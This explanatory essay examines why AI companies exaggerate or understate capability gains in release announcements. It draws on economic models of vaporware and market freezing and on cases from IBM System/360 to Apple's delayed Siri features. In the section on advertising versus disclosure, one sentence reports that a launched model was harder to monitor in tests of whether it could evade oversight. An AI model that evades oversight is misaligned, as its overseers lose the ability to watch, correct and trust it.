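# Commercial incentives to exaggerate or downplay capability gains in AI release communications

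## What does an AI release announcement say, and who reads it?

An AI release announcement is the set of documents and remarks with which a company presents a new model to the public. The main document is the launch post, a page on the company's website that usually includes a table of test scores. The announcement also includes a safety and testing report, a price list, terms of access, a briefing for reporters and executives' social media posts. The company writes nearly all of this material and has considerable freedom to present the model as a leap or a modest update.

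Until recently, researchers looked to peer-reviewed papers to learn how good the best AI systems were. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, a survey of 139 releases, that press releases and company blog posts have taken over that role. Researchers and the public now learn about the state of the art largely from the companies that sell the models.

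### The parts of a release

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The launch had most of the usual parts of an AI release.

An AI release announcement starts with the model's name. In "Fable 5.2", "Fable" is the product line and "5.2" is the version. No outside body decides how much better a model must be to get a new number, so the number is a small claim about progress, though not a very reliable one. A step from 5.1 to 5.2 sounds like maintenance, and Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), begins with "We've upgraded". Yet the company's own table shows the score on a simulated robotics test rising from 27.6% to 64.9%.

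The post then lists headline achievements. Anthropic wrote that before release the models had solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices, and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (rewritten it so that a computer can check it) in 30 hours. Price and access come next. The models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that providers count to measure use). Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

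Most of the numbers are in the benchmark table. The table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares the new model on fourteen tests with its predecessor, another Claude model and two rivals, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Footnotes give some of the test conditions and refer readers to the safety report for the rest.

Companies often hold a press briefing for a big launch, where the language is looser than in the written announcement. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI was not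 officially calling the model AGI and that Brockman was giving a personal view, a distinction few headlines make.

### Benchmark, harness and system card

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. An older one, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 academic subjects, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark, because the result also depends on the harness, meaning the software, tools and instructions around the model during the test.

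The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan shows in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that the size of GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3 Opus on MMLU depended on how GPT-4o was prompted. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% when instructed to reason step by step before answering, but 87.2% with the method used for every other model in the comparison. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, so GPT-4o led by 1.9 points with the first method and 0.4 with the second.

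The harness is a much bigger piece of software when the model works as an agent, running commands or operating a desktop. In a testimonial for Astra on OpenAI's website, an executive at the software company Cognition described putting the model into the harness of Devin, the company's coding agent, and reported a top score on Cognition's internal benchmark. A customer with a worse harness may not see the same gain.

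The system card (or model card) is the safety and testing report that a company publishes with a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that "model card" is the older term and strictly covers the model alone, but companies mix the two in practice. The format varies widely, which makes it hard to compare companies' safety results. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models (models at or near the most capable of their time) and 100 model cards from the sharing platform Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. When they scored 50 models against a disclosure standard that drew on the EU's AI Act, a few frontier labs reached 80% and most providers fell below 60%. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that most system cards cover only the underlying model and leave out the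 controls around it, such as logging and rate limits.

### The readers

Customers want to know whether to switch and what it will cost, but some can use a table of scores better than others. *GardenBench* (2026) cites research arguing that people's ability to apply benchmark results depends largely on their technical sophistication, which favours professionals with AI experience.

Ordinary users react to what a company promises as well as to the model it releases. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compares sentiment before and after each release in 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. After Anthropic's releases, the share of positive posts rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points and the share of negative posts fell by 4.4. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the positive share fell by 8.1 points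 and the negative share rose by 16.0. Expectations about the future and OpenAI's promises of better capabilities shaped much of the discussion of GPT-4o. Reddit users are not the same group as AI companies' customers, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of the model.

Investors also have to interpret release announcements, with money at stake. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked listed firms by how closely their share prices moved with growth in AI use. Over the five days around a release by a frontier lab, the most exposed firms beat the least exposed by 1.7%. After adjustment for standard market factors, the gap was 0.9% and statistically weaker. Other releases moved prices less. The gap still averaged about 0.34% in weeks without a frontier release, so launches explain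 only part of it. The study also covers firms across the whole economy, and its design cannot separate reactions to an announcement's wording from reactions to the model.

Rival labs read the results tables in each other's announcements and copy scores from them. According to Chan, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with GPT-4 using year-old scores from OpenAI's March 2023 post. OpenAI had since released a better version of GPT-4. Researchers looking for a job also have reasons to care which lab is ahead, and the labs presumably write with them in mind too.

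Journalists report on the post within hours. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, repeated Anthropic's speed and price figures the same day. Gangwar also reminded readers that government directives had forced earlier models in the line off the market, which few companies would emphasize in their own announcements.

Regulators look for whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, a degree of dangerous capability at which a company's safety policy requires extra safeguards. Two days before the Astra launch, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety policy. Independent safety testers check companies' claims, and their reports change how others read the next launch. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quoted TechCrunch's observation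 that the release was Anthropic's first since a third-party report, which the evaluator METR had published four days earlier.

All of these people get the same page. In *A natural language interface for everyday life*, Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026) studied the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and concluded that in 2024 and 2025 the audiences for such material "expanded and blurred". Research blog posts circulated as public spectacle, and evidence of general ability was mixed with sales copy.

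Because customers and officials read the same announcement, it is awkward for a company to tell them different things. In Anthropic's table, Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% on a cybersecurity benchmark, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. That gives the head of security at a bank a reason to apply for access, and an official who worries about hackers a reason to ask about safeguards. But a company can shift the emphasis from one document to the next. OpenAI gave the Critical finding its own safety post, then opened its launch message to developers, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, by calling Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world".

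### Advertisement or technical disclosure?

Some observers read a launch post purely as advertising. A frontier model is expensive to build, the company needs to start recovering that money at release, and it chooses the tests, comparisons and examples itself. Chan, who takes this view, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o post included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and wonders whether the new model did worse on the other four. Zhang and colleagues also describe the material as oriented towards sales and branding, but they are less interested in whether any given claim is true than in the picture of work and society that the claims create together.

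The reply is that hardly any other product comes with advertising like this. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 warns that people could misuse abilities of this kind to build bioweapons or mount wide-reaching cyberattacks. The table there has Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%, and the text recommends a different Claude model for most everyday work. At the Astra briefing, Axios reported, OpenAI acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. It is hard to see what a pure advertiser would gain by volunteering that. (A warning about power is a different matter, since it can flatter the product.)

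The detail is real, but it doesn't prove the headline claim. Chan, a critic of these announcements, thinks that specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct and that the problem is the broader claims companies base on them. That seems about right, and it suggests reading the footnotes first. In the notes under its table, Anthropic discloses that it ran the robotics test internally and that each lab's scores on the cybersecurity benchmark come from different tasks. The 76.3% for Mythos and the 61% for OpenAI's model in the same row are therefore barely comparable.

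### Size, timing and meaning

The claims in release announcements are of three kinds. Claims about size concern how much better the model is, such as Anthropic's "up to 30% faster". Claims about timing concern how soon people can have it, as when OpenAI promised Astra to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days". Claims about meaning concern what the gain implies, and "Welcome to the AGI era" is a clear example.

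These kinds of claim are not equally easy to check. Anyone with access can test a model's speed, and a promise about dates can be checked when the date arrives. But there may never be a test that could refute a claim about meaning. Brockman, for example, left it to users to decide whether Astra was AGI. Many sentences mix the kinds. Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as offering "an early glimpse of how AI will soon contribute to scientific progress", which combines a forecast, a vague date and a hint about present ability. Brockman also called Astra a "generational leap", which sounds like a measurement but isn't one. A company can therefore be careful about the size of a gain but careless about its meaning, even within one paragraph.

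### Exaggeration and understatement

Exaggeration means presenting a gain as larger, or nearer to release, than the company's evidence supports. Understatement means presenting a gain as smaller than that evidence supports, or not mentioning it. Both definitions depend on what the company knew when it spoke, because judging claims by later outcomes would also fault companies that were only unlucky. Neither definition requires an intent to deceive, and Chan adds that exaggerated claims are often not deliberate, since measuring a model is difficult.

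Suppose a company's tests show a new model completing 40% of a set of coding tasks. The company exaggerates if it announces 60%. It makes an honest error if it announces 40% and someone later discovers that a bug in the test harness counted failed runs as successes. Saying it hopes the next version will reach 60% is optimism, at least until its own trials of that version stall at 45% and it keeps saying the same thing. Calling the model a joy to code with is puffery, the legal term for praise so vague that no one is expected to rely on it. The company understates the model's ability if it publishes 25%, or drops the test because a safety rule starts to apply at 30%.

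Real cases are less clear because outsiders rarely see the company's evidence. A lower score on an independent test (one not run by the developer) shows how the model performs in another organization's test harness, but it doesn't by itself prove anything about what the developer knew.

Even when readers can see the data, they may not be able to tell the motive. After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tested whether it helped people with the steps of making a biological weapon, which it split into five parts, from the first idea to the release of the agent. By Chan's account, experts with access to GPT-4 did better at all five parts and students at three, and the combined improvement was statistically significant. OpenAI instead treated the parts as five separate experiments, which makes the threshold for significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. Chan thinks this was the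 wrong correction because the parts belong to one task. If he is right, OpenAI understated the risk relative to its own data, but it is still unclear whether anyone there chose the method to get that result or just misapplied a standard statistical precaution.

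## When does it pay to announce more than one has, or sooner?

One launch is rarely enough to show why a company chose its words. Economists have instead worked out when a firm would have a reason to overclaim. Most of their work concerns preannouncements, which are deliberate statements about a product made well before anyone can buy it. This work grew out of the computer industry, where so many products arrived late or never that people began calling them vaporware. The same reasoning applies to a firm that promises a product too early and a firm that promises a better product than it has, because in both cases buyers have to act before they can check the claim.

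### What a firm gains from an early promise

A customer who buys a durable product today is out of the market for a while, so a firm with nothing to sell yet would like people to hold off. Economists call it market freezing when a promise makes them wait. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) cites Dranove and Gandal's finding that the announcement of DIVX slowed the adoption of DVD, a rival video disc format. *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* (Mukherjee) describes how HP promised a tablet called the TouchPad in 2011, the year Apple released the iPad 2, and committed itself to specific features. People on public forums were willing to wait for it. HP still lost the market to Apple, but some of its customers had delayed switching.

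A promise can also deter competitors, since a company deciding whether to develop a similar product may drop the idea if it hears that another firm has nearly finished. It may also raise the firm's share price, which helps if the firm needs to raise money or pays its staff in stock.

A firm that talks up next year's model may also reduce its own current sales, along with its competitors', because customers wait, and its promise sets the standard by which people will judge the product. Jung (2011), in *Signaling quality with new product preannouncements*, models an entrant that faces an established competitor and knows the true quality of its forthcoming product. In this model, exaggerating that quality persuades more customers to wait, but the entrant may lose significant sales if the product falls short.

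### Why a single announcement carries no information

Choi and colleagues ask whether buyers can rely on anything a firm tells them about a product they cannot yet see. Their model has one firm, many buyers and an older product that anyone can buy at a competitive price. The firm is developing a new product that turns out either strong or weak. The firm's research ability is the probability that the product is strong, which the firm knows and the buyers don't. The firm learns the product's quality before buyers do and makes an announcement. Each buyer then either buys the old product and sticks with it, or waits for the new one, whose quality becomes clear when it arrives. Some buyers lose more than others by waiting. Buyers have no recourse if the firm breaks its promise.

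Choi and colleagues' model is algebraic, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose there are 1,000 buyers, and what they lose by going without is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Waiting is worth 10 if the new product is strong and 4 if it is weak. All 1,000 would wait if they knew it was strong, and 400 would if they knew it was weak. Suppose also that ability is spread evenly across firms between 0 and 1. Buyers who know nothing about this particular firm put the chance of a strong product at 1/2, so waiting is worth 7 on average and 700 people wait.

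Suppose the firm makes only one announcement. If buyers believed it, "strong" would bring in 1,000 waiting customers and "weak" only 400, so a firm with a weak product would also say "strong", since it has nothing to lose. Buyers can work this out, so they ignore the announcement, and 700 of them wait whatever the firm says. Game theorists call a statement like this, which is free to make and impossible to verify at the time, cheap talk.

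### How the next product makes honesty worth something

The answer changes if the firm will release another product, because buyers learn about its ability from the first one even without an announcement. A firm of ability 0.8 is four times as likely to produce a strong product as a firm of ability 0.2, so a strong product makes high ability more likely. After seeing one, buyers estimate the firm's ability as E(θ²)/E(θ), where θ is ability and E is the average across firms. If ability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. After a weak product, the estimate is (E(θ) − E(θ²))/(1 − E(θ)), or 1/3. Waiting for the second product is therefore worth 8 after a strong first product and 6 after a weak one, compared with 7 at the start, and 800 buyers wait in the first case and 600 in the second.

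Announcements give buyers something more to learn. Once the first product arrives, they know how good it is and also whether the firm told the truth about it. A firm with a weak product can lie, and more people will wait for it now. Or it can admit the weakness, lose those people, and keep a better name for the next round. It lies when

buyers gained now × profit on a weak product > δ × buyers lost next time × expected profit next time

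where δ is the weight of the second round relative to the first.

The last term differs between firms. An able firm is more likely to have a strong product to sell to the extra people who wait next time, so a good reputation is probably worth more to it than to a less able firm. Choi and colleagues show that, as a result, a firm with a weak product admits it if the firm's ability is above a cut-off, and claims to have a strong one if its ability is below. Firms with a strong product always say so.

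To find the cut-off in the example, suppose the firm earns 20 for each waiting buyer if its product is strong and 8 if it is weak, which is the ratio that follows from the worked version of the model in the paper's appendix. If both rounds count equally, the cut-off falls at an ability of about 0.36. Buyers then draw these conclusions from the first round:

| First product | Buyers' estimate of ability | Buyers who wait next time |
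|---|---|---|
| Strong, announced as strong | 0.67 | 800 |
| Weak, announced as weak | 0.57 | 745 |
| Weak, announced as strong | 0.17 | 501 |

Because buyers allow for the chance that a firm is lying, announcing a strong product now persuades 777 of them to wait rather than all 1,000. Admitting that the product is weak persuades 400. A firm with a weak product therefore gains 377 buyers by lying, at a profit of 8 each, or about 3,000 in all, but loses 244 buyers in the next round. For a firm of ability 0.8, each of those lost buyers is worth 17.6 on average, or about 4,300 in all, so it tells the truth. For a firm of ability 0.1, each is worth 9.2, or about 2,250 in all, so it lies.

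In the middle row, a firm that admits a flop ends up with a better reputation than it started with, 0.57 against 0.5, because only fairly able firms admit flops.

The result depends heavily on how much weight firms give the second round. If it counts half as much as the first, the cut-off rises to about 0.70, and most firms would lie about a weak product. Below a weight of 0.3, no firm admits to a weak product, and announcements again carry no information. For every firm to be honest, the second round would have to matter more than three times as much as the first.

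In its antitrust case against IBM, the US Justice Department accused the company of announcing computers prematurely. IBM's defenders Fisher, McGowan and Greenwood replied that deliberate falsehood was "highly improbable" because a firm that lied would ruin its reputation. Choi and colleagues accept that reputation can deter lying, but find that it deters only some firms. Less able firms lie routinely because a good reputation is worth little to them.

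Choi and colleagues also prove that buyers do better on average when firms are free to make announcements, even false ones, than when announcements are banned. The firm's own profit can be higher or lower. Buyers learn something from the announcement and more from seeing who lied. But the proof assumes that buyers understand the incentives and discount claims accordingly, as the 777 do. People who take announcements at face value, whom the model leaves out, could easily end up worse off.

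### Truthful harm and spent reputations

Choi and colleagues caution that the buyers in their model don't care what other people buy. Many technology products have network effects, meaning they become more useful to each user as more people use them. Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that network effects can hold back a better technology, because the first people to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. Network effects can also make a new technology take over too quickly, stranding owners of the old one. The timing of an announcement can decide which happens, because it affects how many more buyers join the old network before the new one opens.

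Every announcement in Farrell and Saloner's model is true. Buyers who wait for the new product are well informed and glad they waited, but their choice can hurt existing owners of the old product and later buyers who would have preferred it. An announcement's accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether it does harm, since lies can leave buyers better off on average in the other model.

*Vaporware* (Levy, 1996), by an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, models false product announcements in a market with network effects. Two firms sell the same product, and one of them will release an upgrade at date 3, 4 or 5. Buyers don't know which. If they did, they would all join the upgrading firm's network one period before the upgrade and pay a price above cost to do so. A firm that can't deliver until date 5 would like buyers to join earlier, so it is tempted to announce date 3.

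Whether a firm gains by announcing too early a date depends on what buyers believed beforehand. If they put the chance of date 3 above a half and the chance of date 4 above a third, both of the slower firms announce date 3. If only date 3 is above its threshold, only the slowest firm lies. The firm that will ship at date 4 tells the truth, because buyers who caught it lying would assume it was the slowest firm, and few would pay a premium. If only date 4 is above its threshold, the slowest firm claims date 4. If neither is, every firm tells the truth, because buyers wouldn't believe a false date.

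In Levy's account, then, a good reputation makes lying profitable, and a firm that lies successfully uses up that reputation. This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, in whose model the firms with the best prospects protect their reputations most carefully. The difference is that Levy's firm has only one upgrade to sell, so it has no later product that would benefit from a good reputation. Choi's firm has another product coming, though in its last round it too would say anything. Levy suggests that in a longer game a firm might build trust by shipping on time and then exploit it.

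Levy's published 1997 article seems to lean the other way. Choi and colleagues cite it alongside IBM's defenders for the view that fear of losing their reputation keeps firms honest. The marketing researchers Bayus, Jain and Rao describe it as finding no incentive to lie. The working paper doesn't support that reading.

### Which firms bluff

In *Vaporware*, Bao (2008) finds that misleading preannouncements pay only for a firm with a sufficiently small market share, and only when the new product is a large enough improvement on the existing one. Bao argues that a promised product leads buyers to delay purchases from every firm, including the one making the promise. If buyers across the whole market hold off in equal proportion, a firm with 80% of the market loses four sales for every one its rivals lose, while a firm with 10% loses one for every nine. Until the 2000s, the firms usually suspected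 of making such promises were dominant ones protecting their position.

Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, look at competitors instead of customers. In their model, a firm announces a product to discourage rivals from developing their own, and only firms with intermediate development costs bluff. Presumably a firm with low costs can release the product on time and has no need to bluff, while a firm with very high costs has too little to gain from deterring rivals. Choi and colleagues object that the model assumes a penalty for false announcements without explaining where it comes from, and they try to derive one in their own model.

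The firms that lie are the less able ones in Choi, the small ones in Bao and those with middling costs in Bayus. One company could be all three, so these answers are largely compatible. But they differ on which firms to watch. An antitrust authority worries about the market leader, which has the least reason to bluff in Bao's model.

### What investors pay for

Economists measure investors' reactions to announcements with event studies. They estimate how a share's price would have moved if it had followed the market, and call the difference between its actual and estimated movement around the day of the announcement its abnormal return.

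Share prices rise slightly, on average, when companies announce or launch new products. Eslami, Eshghi and Sadeh (2025), in *New Product Development Announcements and Shareholder Value*, pooled 59 studies of 56,262 events and found an average abnormal return of 1.2%. Preannouncements moved prices more than launches did, and large firms gained less. Grube, Maier and Bijmolt, in *Product Introduction Events and Stock Returns*, combined 1,089 estimates from 71 studies and found an average of 0.70%. Prices moved more before the event than after it, which they attribute to leaks and anticipation. Returns were 2.60 percentage points higher when the news came from outside parties, such as regulators, than when it came from the company itself. Drug approvals probably explain much of that gap, since approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration stood out even more in an earlier version of the analysis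 (2025).

Averages like these mix careful statements with wild ones. Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) separated them, using a sample of software and hardware preannouncements. Share prices rose in the short term only when the firm gave specific information about the product. In the long run, shareholders gained if the firm kept reporting on progress. Both effects were larger for firms with a record of reliability. The 2006 working paper, *New Product Preannouncements and Shareholder Value*, measured long-run returns with calendar-time portfolios, which track how a basket of shares in all the firms that recently made a preannouncement performs against the market.

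This evidence suggests that vague announcements earn nothing on the day they are made. That discourages firms from boasting without committing themselves, but gives some encouragement to those willing to invent specifics. The premium for reliability fits both theories of reputation, since a firm whose promises are believed has a reason to protect its reputation but can also profit from abusing it.

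A later study found that vague preannouncements can help a firm. emlyon's *Companies, when to fanfare in product announcements?* describes research by Mishra and Dalman (2023), who matched 149 product launches in the *Wall Street Journal* with preannouncements from the year before. They classed 78 of the preannouncements as costly because the firm had committed to something concrete, as when Netflix said in 2011 that it had agreed to pay $1 billion for streaming rights. The other 71 were costless, like Coca-Cola's remark in 2005 that it would add new flavours. Mishra and Dalman measured abnormal returns from six days before the launch to six days after it. Shares rose at launch only when the earlier preannouncement had been costless, and the gain carried over into sales. After a costly one, investors already expected the product.

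The study suggests that a firm can say little beforehand and still be rewarded at launch. It doesn't show that empty promises pay, because by design it covers only products that were eventually released.

Investors also respond to how product news is worded. Lam, Doukas and colleagues found that new products described positively in the financial press earned abnormal returns 2.7 percentage points higher than those that were not, and that these announcements lowered the value of rival firms. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *How new product announcements affect share price and sales*, a one-standard-deviation increase in the information about innovation in an announcement was associated with a 23% larger market reaction over three days and higher sales the following year. Better disclosure may persuade people, or firms with better products may just have more to disclose. The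 higher sales make the second explanation at least as likely.

The Mack Institute's *Product Innovation, Market Sentiment, and Resource Allocation*, which covers close to 19,000 product versions from 180 listed firms between 1994 and 2023, also found that competitors' cumulative returns fell sharply after an announcement. A firm that wants to lower a rival's share price has some reason to make an announcement, whatever its content.

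All of this can help an exaggerator because investors often seem unable to see through the claims. Michigan State University's *Stock market fails to predict product performance* (2017) describes a study of 208 cars that manufacturers preannounced in the US between 2001 and 2014. Investors' immediate reaction correctly predicted how a car would later perform only 48% to 55% of the time, about as good as chance.

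Investors do not always welcome product launches. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Stock Reactions to Cybersecurity Product Introductions*, found that launches of security products lowered share prices slightly on average, while launches of AI-driven products and launches by firms that spent heavily on research did better. Here too, the AI launches may have done better because the mention of AI impressed investors or because the products were better.

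The main gap in this work is that almost none of it separates true announcements from false ones. A positive average return on preannouncements shows that announcing tends to pay, but testing whether exaggeration pays would require a sample of known exaggerations.

### How well the models fit AI companies

The economists who built these models did not have AI labs in mind, so the comparison from here on is inference.

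Market freezing depends on buyers who can't easily switch after they buy, such as someone buying a mainframe, or a DVD player in the 1990s. A developer who pays for an AI model by the token can often try another one by changing a setting, so they have little reason to wait, and a promised release does little to delay their purchases. A bank that signs a long contract, or builds its software around one lab's tools, is closer to the buyer in economic models of market freezing.

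For subscribers, the effect may work in the lab's favour. Someone who stays with a chatbot because a better version is coming usually keeps paying in the meantime. The lab therefore doesn't give up current sales, which removes most of the cost that holds back Bao's large firms. This is close to Mukherjee's set-up, in which an established firm announces its next product to stop users from leaving for a newcomer with better technology.

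Mukherjee thinks such firms must now either tell the truth or say nothing, because the press and social media punish deliberate vaporware too heavily. This holds up fairly well for AI models on sale, since anyone with an account can test them and outside results can appear within days. An inflated score may still win a day of headlines and some new subscriptions, but people won't believe it for long.

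Customers can't run an unreleased model, so they can't test what a lab says about its next system or about a stronger one it keeps for internal use. Unless the lab gives outside testers early access, customers have only its record to judge those claims by.

Even after release, the punishment for exaggeration may be weaker than in the theoretical models. Choi and colleagues assume that quality becomes clear when the product arrives. But a customer who gets worse results than the launch post promised may not know whether the claim was false, the workload was unusual or the harness was poor. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, gained 1.5 points on a standard test from a change of instructions alone. Claims about a release's meaning, such as talk of an "AGI era", never reach a point at which they can be checked. The best protection against them may be that investors don't reward vague announcements,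 as Sorescu and colleagues found, although their evidence comes from ordinary software and hardware, and AI investors may be more excitable.

Deterring rivals looks like the weakest motive for exaggerating or announcing early. A start-up might abandon a product after hearing that a big lab is about to offer the same thing, but another big lab that hears of a coming leap seems more likely to speed up.

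Labs release new models every few months, which should encourage honesty because a lab that lies about one model can nearly always be punished at the next release. But a lab that expects to run out of money before then, or believes that the next model will decide the contest, is effectively in its last round of competition. In Choi's model, firms in the last round say whatever brings in the most buyers.

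Fundraising breaks another assumption of Choi's model, that a firm's research ability is fixed. Announcements in that model only change what customers do. But an AI lab's ability depends heavily on computing power, which it can buy. A lab that raises money by exaggerating its next AI model can spend it on chips that bring that model closer to what it promised. This gives labs a reason to overclaim to investors that they don't have with customers, and investors are mostly asked to fund AI models that nobody can test yet.

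## What happened to firms that promised products too early?

An economist building a model can assume that a firm knows its product is weak. In real cases, what the firm knew is usually the hardest thing for outsiders to establish, and few of the best-known disputes over early announcements ended with a court ruling on it.

### IBM's System/360

In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of compatible computers meant to replace nearly everything it sold. IBM kept that central promise. The first machines reached customers in 1965, and the line became a huge commercial success. But the main operating system, OS/360, was about a year late, and IBM never gave a full commercial release to the software that was supposed to let many people share one of the larger machines at once.

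Control Data, a much smaller firm than IBM, had the strongest complaint. Its 6600 was then the fastest computer in the world. Within months of the first System/360 announcement, IBM said it would build something faster. Control Data complained that customers stopped ordering the 6600 while they waited to see IBM's machine. IBM delivered that machine, the Model 91, in late 1967 and built fewer than two dozen.

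Control Data sued IBM in December 1968, and the Justice Department brought its antitrust case a month later. IBM settled with Control Data in 1973 by selling it a subsidiary on favourable terms. As part of the deal, Control Data destroyed the computer index it had built to search IBM's internal documents. The government's lawyers had also been using that index. The government dropped its case in 1982, before the judge had ruled.

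IBM wanted to compete with the 6600. Its chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., wrote an angry memo in 1963 asking how a laboratory of 34 people had beaten his company to the fastest machine. But that motive doesn't show that IBM thought the Model 91 was impossible, or that it knew the machine would take three years.

IBM's defenders Fisher, McGowan and Greenwood, in a passage that Choi and colleagues quote, argued that an announcement made in good faith helps competition even if the firm later can't deliver, because it tells customers and rivals what the firm expects to do. That seems right for customers who can judge how uncertain the forecast is, but a rival could still lose a year of orders because of a sincere mistake. The argument also makes any judgment of IBM depend on what its managers believed in 1964, which no court in the government's case ever decided.

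### Microsoft Windows and the 1995 hearing

Microsoft announced Windows in November 1983 and said it would ship the following spring. It went on sale in November 1985, about eighteen months late. By then the trade press often used the word vaporware, and the journalist Stewart Alsop gave Bill Gates a joke award for the delay.

The obvious target of the announcement was VisiCorp, whose competing product, Visi On, reached customers within weeks of it. Visi On failed, but it might well have failed anyway, because it was expensive and needed more memory and storage than most personal computers had. VisiCorp had also shown Visi On to the public about a year before selling it. Software developers who had planned their own products around a 1984 release more clearly lost out.

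The question of intent came up a decade later in an unrelated case. The Justice Department had negotiated a settlement with Microsoft over its licensing terms and needed a federal judge, Stanley Sporkin, to approve it. At the hearings, Sporkin asked why the settlement did nothing about vaporware. He had seen internal evaluations that credited Microsoft employees with announcing a programming product early to discourage customers from buying a rival product from Borland. In February 1995 he refused to approve the settlement, partly because Microsoft wouldn't disavow the practice. An appeals court overruled him that June, holding that a judge reviewing a settlement could not go beyond the charges the government had brought, and sent the case to another judge, who approved it.

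Sporkin's documents concerned Borland's customers, not Windows. In a memo that surfaced in later litigation, however, a Microsoft executive explained that the purpose of announcing another product early was to freeze the market among computer makers and software developers, and compared this with the original Windows announcement.

This is fairly strong evidence that Microsoft wanted people to wait, but much weaker evidence that anyone there knew in 1983 that the spring date was false. The executive was writing years later, and software teams often miss deadlines they sincerely meant to meet. A company can also make an accurate announcement solely to freeze the market, so a memo about purpose doesn't settle whether Microsoft's announcement was an exaggeration.

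### DIVX and Osborne

DIVX was a disc format backed by the American electronics chain Circuit City. A customer bought a disc for about $4.50, could watch the film for 48 hours from the first play, and then paid again or threw the disc away. Circuit City announced the format in September 1997, about six months after DVD players went on sale in the United States. DIVX players could play ordinary DVDs but DVD players couldn't play DIVX discs, which gave careful buyers a reason to hold off on buying a DVD player.

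DIVX shipped in trial cities in mid-1998 and nationally that autumn, so its announcement was not false. Dranove and Gandal found that the announcement temporarily slowed DVD adoption. Circuit City discontinued DIVX in June 1999, at an after-tax cost of more than $100 million, and customers were left with discs that stopped working two years later. Makers of DVD players lost some early sales, but DVD soon won completely.

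Osborne Computer is said to have hurt itself by announcing new products too early. Its Osborne 1, released in 1981 for $1,795, was among the first successful portable computers. In early 1983 the founder, Adam Osborne, told journalists about its successors. According to the usual story, dealers cancelled their orders for the old model, the company ran out of cash before the new one could replace it, and it went bankrupt that September. Business writers still call this the Osborne effect.

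Historians of computing have several reasons to doubt that Osborne failed because it announced a new model too early. Kaypro sold a competing portable with a larger screen at a similar price, and buyers were starting to want machines compatible with the IBM PC, which the Osborne 1 was not. The company had also grown very fast with weak financial controls. By one insider's later account, an executive found about $150,000 worth of leftover circuit boards for the old model and persuaded the company to spend around $2 million on the other parts needed to build computers from them. If that is right, the announcement hurt a firm that was already in trouble.

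Osborne also delivered the successor it had promised, the Executive, which went on sale in 1983. The announcement was costly because customers could get the improvement only by buying the new machine.

### Apple's more personal Siri

Apple avoided that cost by attaching the promise to a product it was already selling. In June 2024 it presented Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that included a more personal version of its voice assistant, Siri. The new Siri would understand a user's messages, emails and files, see what was on the screen, and act across apps, so a customer could ask it to find a podcast that a friend had recommended. The features were software that would run on the iPhone 16, due that autumn, so people who wanted them had a reason to buy a phone rather than wait.

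Accounts differ on when Apple promised to release its Siri upgrades. The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026) reported that Apple had said they would be available with the new iPhones in autumn 2024. Other accounts describe a rollout over the following year. On 7 March 2025, Apple said the work would take longer and withdrew a television advertisement, starring the actor Bella Ramsey, that showed the new Siri in use.

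The most detailed account of what Apple knew comes from its opponents. South Korea's state pension fund leads a group of shareholders suing the company for fraud, and the National Pension Service's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) combines press reports with the testimony of an unnamed former Apple engineer. These are allegations, and Apple is contesting the case. Set against Apple's public statements, they look like this:

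| Date | What Apple told the public | What insiders later described |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | A video showed Siri using personal information and working across apps | A barely working prototype; Siri staff were surprised by the demonstrations |
| September 2024 | An advertisement showed the new Siri as the iPhone 16 went on sale | A proof of concept |
| 30 January 2025 | Siri would be coming "over the next several months" | First tests on phones around December or January, after which executives decided they couldn't release it |
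| 7 March 2025 | The features would take "longer than we thought" | Features that worked correctly between two-thirds and 80% of the time |

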